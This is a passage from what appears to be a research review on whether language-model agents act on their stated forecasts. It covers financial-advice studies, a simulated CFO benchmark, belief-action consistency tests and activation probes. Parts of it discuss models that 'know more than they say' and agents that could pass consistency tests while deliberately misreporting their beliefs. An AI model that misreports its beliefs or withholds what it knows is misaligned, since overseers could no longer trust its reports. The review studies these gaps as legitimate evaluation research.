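The researchers' prompt lists the person's full finances, explains the tax and pension rules, and asks for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's apparent patience falls to an ordinary level. A model's preferences are unlikely to change that much between prompts, so the high figure probably reflects how GPT-5.2 answers casual questions.

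Some of the advice does look like a response to risk. When a prompt mentioned the wider economy, usually a worry about inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and a share allocation 2 points lower. But the user supplied the worry, and GPT-5.2 may have deferred to it without thinking a recession more likely. It also recommends a reserve to almost everyone, and its advice mentioned accessible savings 84% of the time, though only 6% of respondents had raised the subject.

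The advice after a job loss is harder to explain. When income falls by about half, GPT-5.2 recommends cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of accessible savings. A rational person in the researchers' model would draw on those savings and barely reduce spending. GPT-5.2 therefore tells people to build a reserve but to use little of it in the kind of emergency it is meant for.

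Cutting spending in line with income would make sense if the person expected to earn less permanently. The advice might therefore reflect a pessimistic forecast of how long unemployment lasts, or GPT-5.2 might just be repeating the common advice to economise after losing a job. Choukhmane and colleagues did not ask it how long the unemployment would last. Adding information about the person's wealth to the respondents' prompts left the drop in spending almost unchanged, so the lack of that information doesn't explain the drop. The researchers' own prompt made the drop smaller and shorter. GPT-5.2 also answered each query independently, without seeing its earlier advice to build the reserve.

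Round numbers also make it harder to infer expectations from this advice. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the saving rates that GPT-5.2 recommended. Suppose the village agent has logarithmic utility and stores only multiples of 10 units. Storing 10 units would then imply that it expects a drought with a probability of 8%, and storing 20 would imply 25%. Its expectation could rise from 10% to 15% without changing how much it stores.

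### A company that has to survive for eleven years

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a threat and find a way to prepare for it, neither of which the problems above required. The test used EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer lending company. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. A language-model agent manages its finances for 132 months, and the run ends with a score of zero if cash falls below zero.

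Each month, the agent can make up to 20 enquiries. It can check the cash balance, read past accounts, look at market data or run a cash-flow projection. It then takes one of three actions: close the books, ask for outside capital or do nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts but uses up the month's action. The software erases the conversation every month, so the agent must keep notes to carry information forward.

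Raising capital takes foresight because a request can fail, and the money from a successful one arrives one to six months later. Loans are easier to get than money from selling shares, but they add interest payments. Each successful share sale makes the next one less likely to succeed, and after three, the chance of success is 42% of what it would otherwise be under the same market conditions.

The company's own results vary randomly from run to run, but the economy follows the same path every time. Han and colleagues took this path from real data for January 2015 to December 2025 and removed the dates so that models could not recognise the events. They tested eleven models, along with two finance professionals who had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. These are the results for the professionals and three of the models, with amounts in millions of dollars:

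| Manager | Survival | Average peak cash | Average capital raised | Share of actions that were "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 181.2 | 207.1 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 100.2 | 92.4 | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | 54.2 | 61.9 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 38.9 | 1.7 | 99.1% |

Four other models survived in 20% of their runs, and the remaining four never did. The first group included Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger relative of Qwen3.5-9B. Each model had five runs, and Qwen3.5-9B survived four while Qwen3.5-397B survived one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur about a fifth of the time.

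Most failures came between months 40 and 60. Han and colleagues write that conditions turned from favourable to adverse in that period, and that the experts had anticipated the change by building up cash in the first 20 months, while most models failed to prepare.

Some of the figures in the paper don't match. The text gives an overall survival rate of 16%, but the eleven models' rates in the results table average about 19%. (The table's own average of 26% includes the humans.) Without Gemini-3.1-Pro, the average is exactly 16%, so Han and colleagues may have added that model after writing the text. The table also lists a 50% survival rate for Gemini over five runs, which is impossible. Gemini's average score and spread would fit two runs, one of which failed.

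The text also describes most models' cash as near the initial 15 million, but the average peaks in the table are 39 to 78 million for every model except Qwen3.5-9B. Both could be true if the companies held that much cash only briefly.

### Two companies that ran out of cash

Han and colleagues describe two of the failed runs in detail. In the first, GPT-5.4 began with nine enquiries. It noticed that the company had lent far more over the past year than it had been repaid, and concluded that "survival depends on moderating growth or raising capital soon". It then ran a cash-flow projection with the default settings. The projection showed cash doubling to 30.6 million within a year, and GPT-5.4 dropped the concern.

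GPT-5.4 never returned to that analysis. Cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24, fell to $1.9 million in month 34 and recovered to about $15 million by month 52. By then, the model had almost stopped checking and was working from old figures. In month 58, it described cash as "healthy at $6.3M" when the company had $0.55 million left. The company ran out of money a month later.

In the other run, Qwen3.5-397B made 45 cash-flow projections in 34 months but never looked at the company's accounts. From month 18, it assumed that lending would grow by 3% a month, although the loan portfolio was shrinking and none of the three actions directly controlled the portfolio's growth. It first asked for capital in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the company then ran out of cash.

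Han and colleagues call this "analysis without action". For most of the run, however, the model relied on wrong assumptions and projected that cash would grow, so waiting was consistent with its projections. The company also failed before the adverse period began, so this run is not evidence that the model overlooked a coming downturn.

### Why the cash reserves do not reveal expectations

No agent had to state the probability of a downturn. The cash-flow projections don't provide it either, because they show what would follow from the agent's assumptions, not how likely those assumptions are to hold. The experiment also can't show whether agents hold more cash when the risk is higher, since the economy follows a single fixed path.

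Low reserves in EnterpriseArena do not show that an agent thought a downturn was unlikely. GPT-5.4's stated aim was to avoid "unnecessary dilution or debt". (Dilution is the reduction in existing owners' share of a company when it sells new shares.) That preference alone could explain low reserves. Other agents may have tried to raise money and failed, as Qwen3.5-9B did in about three-quarters of its attempts. An agent that has lost track of its balance may believe that it is well prepared.

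High reserves are just as ambiguous. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest reserves, but it seems to have started building them to support expansion. It rated the company's risk as low at the start, as GPT-5.4 did, yet it requested capital by month 3, giving the reason that "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively".

A company can also accumulate cash without any preparation. Llama-3.3-70B raised no capital, and its cash still peaked at 38.8 million on average. GPT-5.4 raised almost none and reached 38.9 million. An inactive manager therefore reaches a peak of about 39 million, and only cash above that level could be a sign of preparation.

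The scoring rule gives agents a reason to raise money that has nothing to do with a downturn. The final score adds five times the last year's revenue to the remaining cash and subtracts a small charge for enquiries. Money from selling shares carries no interest, so every dollar the company raises this way and keeps adds a dollar to the score. GPT-5.4 mentioned in month 58 that the score rewards revenue and cash, so at least one agent had this information. The human experts' cash never fell much below the initial 15 million, and they ended with 136.7 million, which made up about 90% of their score. Raising money would have been a good choice for them even in a world without downturns.

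The size of the experts' requests also explains much of their reserves. The experts raised more than twice as much as Qwen3.5-9B, although they succeeded in raising money about three times per run and Qwen3.5-9B about four times. The chance of selling shares doesn't depend on the amount requested, so a manager who understands the rules should ask for a lot at once. The experts may also have known what was coming. Han and colleagues had two finance professionals with the same years of experience check the simulation, including its full course over time, and these could be the same people, who may have done the checking first.

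It isn't clear how much the economy contributed to the failures. Months 40 to 60 correspond to spring 2018 through early 2020. Interest rates rose for part of that period, but the American economy was growing, and the pandemic recession came later. GPT-5.4's company had already come close to running out of cash in month 34. The lending business may have gone through a cycle of its own, in which case an agent could have prepared by studying the accounts, without forecasting the economy.

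### A town with more tourists

Regmi and colleagues, in whose simulated town agents kept nearly all of a cash grant, also varied how much business the town received. Its economy depends partly on tourists, and the researchers compared runs averaging 0.5 tourist arrivals per hour with runs averaging 6. They call this twelvefold difference a demand shock, but the arrival rate was constant within each run. The comparison therefore shows how agents behave in quiet and busy towns, not how they react when a quiet town becomes busy.

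Businesses in the busy town took in 4.6 times as much money as those in the quiet town. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Almost nothing else differed. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain, and owners changed about 0.3% of their menu prices in both towns. The agents tried to buy things 1,289 times in an average busy run and 1,262 in a quiet one.

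The agents probably gave this little thought, since they used the tool for setting prices only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 tool calls. Their behavior therefore may not reflect prudence, although a business owner who expects the tourists to leave again has good reason to keep the money and not raise wages. The menus also started with fixed prices, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those prices from the agents' reluctance to change them.

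The grant has a similar weakness as a test of saving. In the 13 days after it was given, agents without a grant spent an average of 1,896 rupees on purchases, so the 5,000-rupee grant was more than twice what an agent would normally spend. An agent would have had to change its habits a great deal to spend it all, whatever it expected of the future.

Regmi and colleagues also removed the agents' memory tools in some runs. They detected no effect on the economy, though with only six matched pairs of runs they could have missed a modest one. Replacing the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured and lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing memory should have made some difference if the agents had learned from experience in the town how much to keep in reserve, but the town had no bad season in those two weeks, so they had little chance to learn about one.

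## How often stated expectations and actions disagree

A language-model agent can forecast a 40% chance of drought and then store no grain. To find out how often forecasts and actions disagree, a researcher has to work out which action each forecast implies and compare it with what the agent did.

### Counting disagreements

Suppose the village lies on a river that floods in some seasons. Before each season, the agent can spend 10 units of grain on a temporary wall that prevents all flood damage. Without the wall, a flood destroys 50 units. If the probability of a flood is p, an agent that doesn't build loses 50p units on average. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average, should therefore build when 50p is greater than 10, so its action threshold is a flood probability of 20%.

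The disagreement rate is the share of decisions in which the action differs from the one the agent's own stated forecast implies. Suppose the researcher records 100 decisions and takes a forecast from a copy of the agent before each one:

| Stated forecast | Builds | Doesn't build | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 20% or below | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The agent acts against its forecast in 30 of 100 seasons, so the disagreement rate is 30%. It under-prepares in 24 of the 60 seasons when its forecast justifies a wall (40%) and over-prepares in 6 of the other 40 (15%). The overall rate doesn't show this difference, since an agent that built every wall its forecast justified and 30 unjustified ones would also have a rate of 30%.

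The disagreement rate also needs to be compared with chance. An agent that built 42 walls in randomly chosen seasons would disagree with these forecasts about 52% of the time, so a rate of 30% is evidence that the forecasts and actions are related. When shocks are rare, however, the rate can be low even if forecasts and actions are unrelated. For example, if the forecast exceeds 20% in only 5 of 100 seasons, an agent that never builds anything has a disagreement rate of 5%.

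Some disagreements matter much more than others. If an agent forecasts a 21% chance of a shock and doesn't build a wall, then by its own estimate it loses half a unit more on average than if it had built one. If the forecast is 60%, it loses 20 units more. The disagreement rate counts both cases equally, so a researcher may also want to add up these expected losses.

A bigger problem is that the 20% threshold rests on an assumption about the agent's preferences. A risk-averse agent would build at forecasts somewhat below 20%, which could explain the six unnecessary walls. An agent that is reluctant to spend grain might build only when its forecast exceeds 40%. If all 24 missing walls fall in seasons with forecasts between 20% and 40%, the agent may be following its forecasts closely but using a higher threshold. If they are spread evenly over all forecasts above 20%, something other than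 the forecast more likely determines what the agent does.

### Disagreement caused by noise

Suppose that when the agent is asked for its forecast twice, the two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold in 20% of decisions. Much of the 30% disagreement may then be noise. As a rough model, assume the agent has a settled view each season, and each answer has the same independent chance e of falling on the wrong side of the threshold. Two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 0.2 when e is about 11%. If the agent always acted on its settled view, its actions would still disagree with its stated forecasts in about 11% of decisions. If its actions were as noisy as its forecasts, noise alone would produce disagreement in 20%.

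Yamin and colleagues measured this noise in four medical tasks. A model read a short description of a patient and gave the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant colic. In a separate context, the same model decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases for each task and repeating each question five times.

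Repeated answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the answers follow a bell curve, a model whose average forecast is 25% will answer below 20% about 31% of the time. With an average forecast of 40%, that happens about 2% of the time. Noise therefore puts answers on the wrong side of the threshold mostly when the average forecast is close to it, which is also where the choice of action matters least.

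Much of the noise comes from the reasoning that precedes an answer. Smolin and Wilder tested how this affects the match between probabilities and decisions in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. A model's probabilities and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. They still predicted each other when they followed different reasoning, but in some cases much less well.

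Asking for the belief and the action in separate contexts therefore adds disagreement that would not arise within a single run, because the agent reasons separately for each. In the village, the researcher can reduce this problem by copying the agent after it has reasoned about the season, then having some copies state a forecast and others decide whether to build. Comparing the average forecast with the share of copies that build removes most of the remaining noise.

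### Information that the forecast leaves out

Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that do not require the researcher to know the agent's preferences. The first, a test of sufficiency, checks that the agent's action provides no information about the outcome beyond what its stated forecast provides.

Suppose that, among all the seasons in which the agent gave a 30% chance of a flood, floods followed in 40% of those when it built a wall and 20% of those when it didn't. Its choices then contained information about floods that its forecasts left out, so such agents must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say". A general preference for walls can't explain this, because it wouldn't make the agent build more often in the seasons when a flood was more likely.

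Yamin and colleagues proved that the test holds for a broad class of near-rational agents, which tend to choose actions with higher expected utility but may choose partly at random. The result also covers agents that are loss averse or give rare events too much weight, but it assumes that an agent's preferences don't depend on the evidence. An agent that simply enjoyed building walls when the river was high would fail the test. Yamin and colleagues count this enjoyment as a form of belief about floods because behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

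All 16 combinations of model and task failed, each with a statistical measure of shared information clearly above zero. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error, along with two measures of how stable the stated probabilities were.

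| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Typical change when told the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

For the stronger models, the stated probability captured most of the information in the action. Adding the action gave an improvement in predictions that was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, and it made predictions worse for DeepSeek-R1 on infant colic. The average improvement was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

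The last column shows how much the answers changed when the prompt said squared error would be used for scoring. For three of the four settings, they changed about as much as when the model was asked again without that statement. Llama's changed more than twice as much, so its stated probabilities depended heavily on how the question was framed.

An agent can fail the sufficiency test without withholding anything. Suppose the true chance of a flood is either 10% or 30% each season, and the agent knows which. It builds only when the chance is 30%, but its stated forecasts are noisy, so it sometimes says 20% in both kinds of season. Among the seasons with a forecast of 20%, floods will follow 30% of the time when it builds and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The agent fails the test even though it acts on its belief and has no tendency to misreport it. Noise with a standard deviation of about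 10 points could explain a fair part of the failures in the medical tasks. Yamin and colleagues found the same failures after recalibrating the probabilities, but recalibration changes the scale of a noisy answer without removing the noise.

Smolin and Wilder ran a related test with a less noisy measure of belief, which they inferred from 16 different responses to each case. Once this belief was taken into account, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the outcome. The average violation was below 5%, measured relative to how common the outcome was. This fits the idea that noise causes much of the failure, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the inferred belief was based partly on the decisions it was supposed to make redundant.

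### Whether choices follow the forecast

An agent that states random forecasts and builds walls at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions contain no information about floods. Yamin and colleagues' second test, for monotonicity, rules this agent out. It checks whether choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the event happens as the stated probability of that event rises.

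In the village, the share of seasons with a wall should rise with the forecast, or at least never fall. The medical tasks are harder to check because the models had three options, and it isn't obvious whether deferring is worth more when the patient is ill or healthy. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and calculated how often the model chose each option in each group. They then checked whether any set of relative values for the three options would make the choices shift steadily in one direction.

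The choices shifted strictly in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another six, the data were consistent with a weaker version of this condition, which allows the choices to stay the same between some groups. Llama clearly violated even the weaker version on the fever task. No model met the strict version for diabetes. One possible reason is that actions hardly varied in that task, at least for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, for which adding the action did not change the predictions.

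An agent that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues proved that no stricter test is possible in this setting without examining the model's internals or making assumptions about its preferences. They also note that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

An agent can also pass the decision tests without having coherent probabilities. If the village agent thinks wet and dry winters are equally likely, and gives a 30% chance of flooding after a wet winter and 10% after a dry one, it should say 20% before it knows the weather. Yamin and colleagues checked whether models followed the equivalent rule in the medical tasks and found substantial errors. The models that did best on the decision tests did not necessarily do best on this check.

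Smolin and Wilder approached the same question by trying to predict a model's choices. They gave each of nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the social deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

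Each model gave 16 separate responses to every case. Three estimated the probability, as a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One answered a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 covered four probability thresholds, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that would gain 4 points or lose 1, and the third described a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Building the flood wall is the same kind of bet, since it gains 40 units of grain if the flood comes and loses 10 if it doesn't.

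Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single number for each case, interpreted as the degree of belief, determines how likely each response is. They inferred this number from the probability assessments and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second number for each case did not improve the predictions. The method also worked quite well for kinds of decisions and domains that they had left out when fitting the statistical model, but only for capable models.

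Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. Performance is measured as improvement over guessing, which puts 50% of pairs in the right order. For example, if the other responses together put 90% of pairs in the right order and the stated probability alone put 87%, it would recover 37 of the 40 percentage points, or about 93%.

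A predictable choice can still disagree with the forecast. An agent that always builds at a 40% chance of flooding is predictable, even if its instructions set the threshold at 20%. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the threshold at which each model acted. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined closely, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often used thresholds that were far off and changed with the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. Such models may have a high disagreement rate because they fail to turn a belief into the right action, rather than because they have no belief.

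### Bets against the model's own forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to a disagreement rate for forecasts of real events. It used 366 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that had all opened after the models' training data ended. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first gave a probability for each event, then received $100 of imaginary money to bet on a market with stated odds.

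If a model thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market price implies 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. Pal and colleagues counted how often models bet against their own forecasts. Every model did so at least 21% of the time in every version of the experiment, and in many cases the GPT models did so more than half the time.

The models also sized their bets poorly. In one version, they were supposed to maximise the logarithm of their money, which means betting a larger share when the gap between forecast and price is larger. Most models ended up further from the best bet than if they had never bet.

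Pal and colleagues checked whether the models understood how to bet by offering them a market on a fair coin that priced heads at 25% or 75%. Six of the seven models always chose the right side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. The models' choices of side were similar whether they were told to maximise money or its logarithm (the correlation was about 85% to 90%). The bets were therefore fairly repeatable, and random betting does not explain why they disagreed with the forecasts.

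The wording of the prompt could be one such reason. The betting prompt printed in the paper shows the model how to size a bet with one worked example, in which the right choice is "Yes". The coin prompt gives an example for each side. If the single example nudged the models towards "Yes", they would often bet "Yes" in the real markets despite a low forecast and still pass the coin test. The paper's main text also says the prompt presented the market as fair, but the printed prompt calls the market "inefficient". This matters because an agent that believes a price is exactly right has no reason to bet on either side.

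The coin test is also much easier because the right probability is obviously 50% and the price is 25 points away from it. On a real question, the forecast might be 47% and the price 45%, so a small change in the forecast would reverse the bet. Comparing bets made for two different goals shows that the bets are repeatable, but not that the forecasts are.

The same GPT models, whose bets often went against their forecasts, acted more consistently with their confidence in a second experiment by Pal and colleagues. After a model answered a factual, scientific, mathematical or programming question, a simulated user challenged the answer, for example by saying that it was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should stick to its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The rank correlation between confidence and the rate of sticking to an answer, which is 1 when the two rise together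 perfectly, averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Opinions and role play

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* has a broader subject than forecasts. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of two-choice questions. One question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of economic theory, and the other describes a situation and asks what the model would do. For example, a model may say that all children should finish school before they start work. It is then asked whether, as a careers adviser, it would encourage a struggling student to stay in school or help the student start work early.

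The twelve models, which date from 2023 and 2024, gave matching answers to between 49% and 76% of the pairs. Random answers would match half the time. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched most often, while Llama-2-7B-Chat did no better than chance. When Xu and colleagues repeated or reworded a sample of the questions, the models mostly gave the same answers, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

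These pairs are a less exact test than comparing a forecast with a threshold. A careers adviser may believe that students should generally finish school and still make an exception for one who is struggling. The economics questions have correct answers, so a mismatch there may only mean that the model knows a definition but can't apply it.

The study's training experiment is more relevant to expectations. Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their answers to one type of question and checked whether their answers to the other type also changed. Many of those answers did not change, and a substantial share moved in the wrong direction. If forecasts are like opinions in this respect, training the village agent to state better flood forecasts might not make it build walls in the right seasons.

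*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said about characters with how they played those characters. It used the trust game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B first predicted how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent. The models then played the game as 50 different characters.

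For each trait, Mannekote and colleagues compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in the game. The median rank correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Asking directly about dollars produced both extremes, 0.83 for Gemma and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models predicted the order correctly for openness and partly backwards for education, however the question was asked.

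These correlations are rather unstable. A trait with only two levels, such as citizenship, can score only 1 or −1. With 50 characters, each level of education contains only a few players, so if education hardly affects the amount sent, the order of the levels in the game is largely due to chance. But the models were clearly wrong about how strongly traits would matter. When asked about dollars, they overestimated by about 55 percentage points the share of the variation that openness would explain.

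Mannekote and colleagues also gave the models their own predictions to read before they played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When given altered predictions instead, the models followed them poorly. A stated expectation in the prompt can therefore influence what a model does, but not reliably.

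In another experiment, the models forecast what a character would send over up to six rounds to a partner that always returned a fixed amount. The forecasts mostly became less accurate for later rounds. Only this experiment among these studies had a sequence of forecasts and actions, but the models were predicting their own moves, not an outside event.

### Why the results differ

Stronger models act on their stated expectations more consistently. The best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who gave nine models the same cases and judged them all in the same way. The studies that found the least agreement used older models. Xu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, and the trust-game models are of similar age. But a model's age doesn't fully explain the differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared only a few months before GPT-5, and neither it nor any other model in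 the betting experiment reached 80% agreement.

The standard for agreement matters at least as much. Suppose the agent that builds a wall only when its forecast exceeds 40% makes 100 forecasts, and 24 fall between 20% and 40%. Its disagreement rate is 24% against a threshold of 20%. Yet it passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its forecast fully determines its action and higher forecasts lead to more walls. Smolin and Wilder could predict its choices almost perfectly. Pal and colleagues used the strictest standard, counting a bet as wrong whenever it was on the wrong side of the price.

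The tasks also differ in how many steps they require, and each extra step gives the model another chance to go wrong. A doctor who gives a 60% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses it is making nearly the same judgement twice. A bettor has to compare a forecast with a price, and a model playing a character has to combine many traits at once. A test of preparation would probably be closer to the bet, because the agent has to weigh the probability of the shock against the resources needed to prepare.

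A rate from one of these studies can't serve as an estimate for the village. Even within one paper, GPT-4o's behaviour under challenge differs greatly from its betting record.

### How people compare

People also act against their stated beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-player games with three options per player, and stated how likely their opponent was to choose each option. In almost half of the games, on average, they did not choose the option with the highest expected payoff given their stated beliefs. Choosing at random would miss that option about two-thirds of the time. The participants appeared to think more about their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing, so the two tasks may have led them to see the same game differently.

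Stated expectations and actions agreed more closely in a study of inflation. *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) compared survey respondents' inflation forecasts with their choices in an investment experiment that paid real money. Most respondents acted on their forecasts as economic theory predicts. Those who didn't tended to have less education and weaker numerical skills.

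Real portfolios respond only weakly to investors' beliefs. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) matched survey answers from clients of the investment company Vanguard to their accounts. An investor who expected the stock market to return 1 percentage point more over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. In the standard theory, the increase is 1/(γσ²) points, where γ is relative risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of returns. With a risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%, the increase is about 6 points.

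Part of the gap comes from inertia. Investors' beliefs did little to predict when they would trade, but helped predict whether they bought or sold when they did. Similarly, if a simulated agent rarely reconsiders its savings, its actions could look unrelated to its forecasts in most periods. The researcher would learn more from the periods in which it made a change.

If people count as having expectations, then perfect agreement is too high a standard, because people don't meet it either. The human figures are only a rough guide to what counts as a good result for an AI agent, because the failure rate expected by chance depends on the number of options. A 50% failure rate is better than chance with three options but not with two.

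### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

None of these AI studies tested how agents prepare for a shock over many periods. The medical, betting and opinion tasks involved separate decisions, and the trust game lasted six rounds at most. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks beyond one-off decisions to future work. The agents in EnterpriseArena managed a company for up to 132 months, but they never had to state the probability of a downturn.

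The action a forecast implies is harder to determine over many periods, because it depends on what the agent has already done and on its forecasts for later seasons as well as the next one. Suppose the flood wall still costs 10 units but lasts for ten seasons. If the chance of a flood is p every season, the wall saves 500p units on average over its lifetime, so the threshold for building falls from 20% to 2%. A researcher who kept using 20% would wrongly count an agent that builds at 5% as over-preparing. Once the wall is up, the agent has no reason to build another, however high its forecast.

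Repeated decisions in the same run also provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions. If the agent writes "walls are a waste of grain" in its notes in the first season and follows that rule for the rest of the run, the log may show 60 cases of under-preparation that all come from one decision. Ten runs of 100 seasons each may therefore contain little more information than ten separate decisions. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty in the disagreement rate from the variation between independent runs.

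## Why the measures differ, and how to take all three in one world

Suppose the village agent reports a 5% chance of drought, a probe on its activations gives 20%, and the agent stores nothing. The agent may know about the risk without reporting it, fail to act on what it knows, or have good reasons to leave the store empty. Under each explanation, the agent would respond differently when the researcher changes something about the village.

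### Knowledge that the answer leaves out

A language model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Yamin and colleagues point out that training a model on human preferences could distort the probabilities it states without changing the ones it acts on.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for knowledge that models don't report when solving arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example a number ten times too large, and let the model continue. The dataset contains 1,400 versions of 500 problems. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them with and without a mode that reasons before answering.

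Given one corrupted and one clean conversation, a linear probe ranked the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time. The models' own words gave almost no sign of the error. Without the reasoning mode, no model expressed any doubt in 258 outputs. When the prompt required a confidence score, the models used only two values, and their error rate was about the same at both.

However, the probe could not predict which errors would spoil the final answer. It ranked those cases above the others 47% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The reported figures imply that each model answered 86 problems and solved at most 27 of them when no error was injected. Only those solved problems could count as spoiled, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to predict failure.

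The gap between what the models encode internally and what they report may also be smaller than it looks. A probe on the averaged input embeddings, before any network computation, ranked about 91% of pairs correctly, so much of the signal is in the words and digits themselves. Goel and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, not whether the earlier step was right, so the models might have reported the error if asked about it.

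To test this explanation in the village, a researcher would collect seasons in which copies of the agent gave the same forecast, then check whether the agent stored more when the probe's drought probability was higher. If it did, its decisions used information missing from its forecasts.

The agent's written reasoning is unlikely to show why the measures differ. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models and model variants 200 factual questions, each with a document that contradicted the right answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The explanations for these opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for explanations that led to the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated ones. This score mostly reflects a text's subject, so it could miss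 one decisive sentence, and GPT-4o's explanations did change with its answers. But in many cases, a model listed the same facts both times and drew opposite conclusions.

### From a forecast to an action

An agent can also work out the right action and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. The model had 50 chances to press one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. The researchers told it to use a standard rule that favours buttons that have given high rewards or that the model has rarely tried.

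The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, identified the rule's preferred button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule. It could evidently act on payoffs it had seen but avoided untried options. A village agent that has never bought insurance might avoid it in the same way, even if its own forecast justified the price.

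Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, come closest to taking all three measures on one agent. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, sees the whole map of a 9×9 grid at every step and has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They asked it questions about the map, decoded its position and progress from its activations, and inferred from 3,194 moves how much it valued each situation. But they used its behaviour to infer its values rather than its expectations. Nothing in the grid happens at random, so the agent has no shocks to expect.

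The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses, measured by its own inferred values, when it doesn't take the best action given the decoded belief. The gap averaged 0.47 when the agent had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Between those two points, the probe's accuracy in decoding the agent's exact location fell from 35% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the match between belief and action without making the decoded belief more precise.

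The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If the values hardly predict what the agent does, a gap calculated from them may reflect the value estimates more than the agent. In three cases, though, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, and interpreting these cases doesn't require value estimates.

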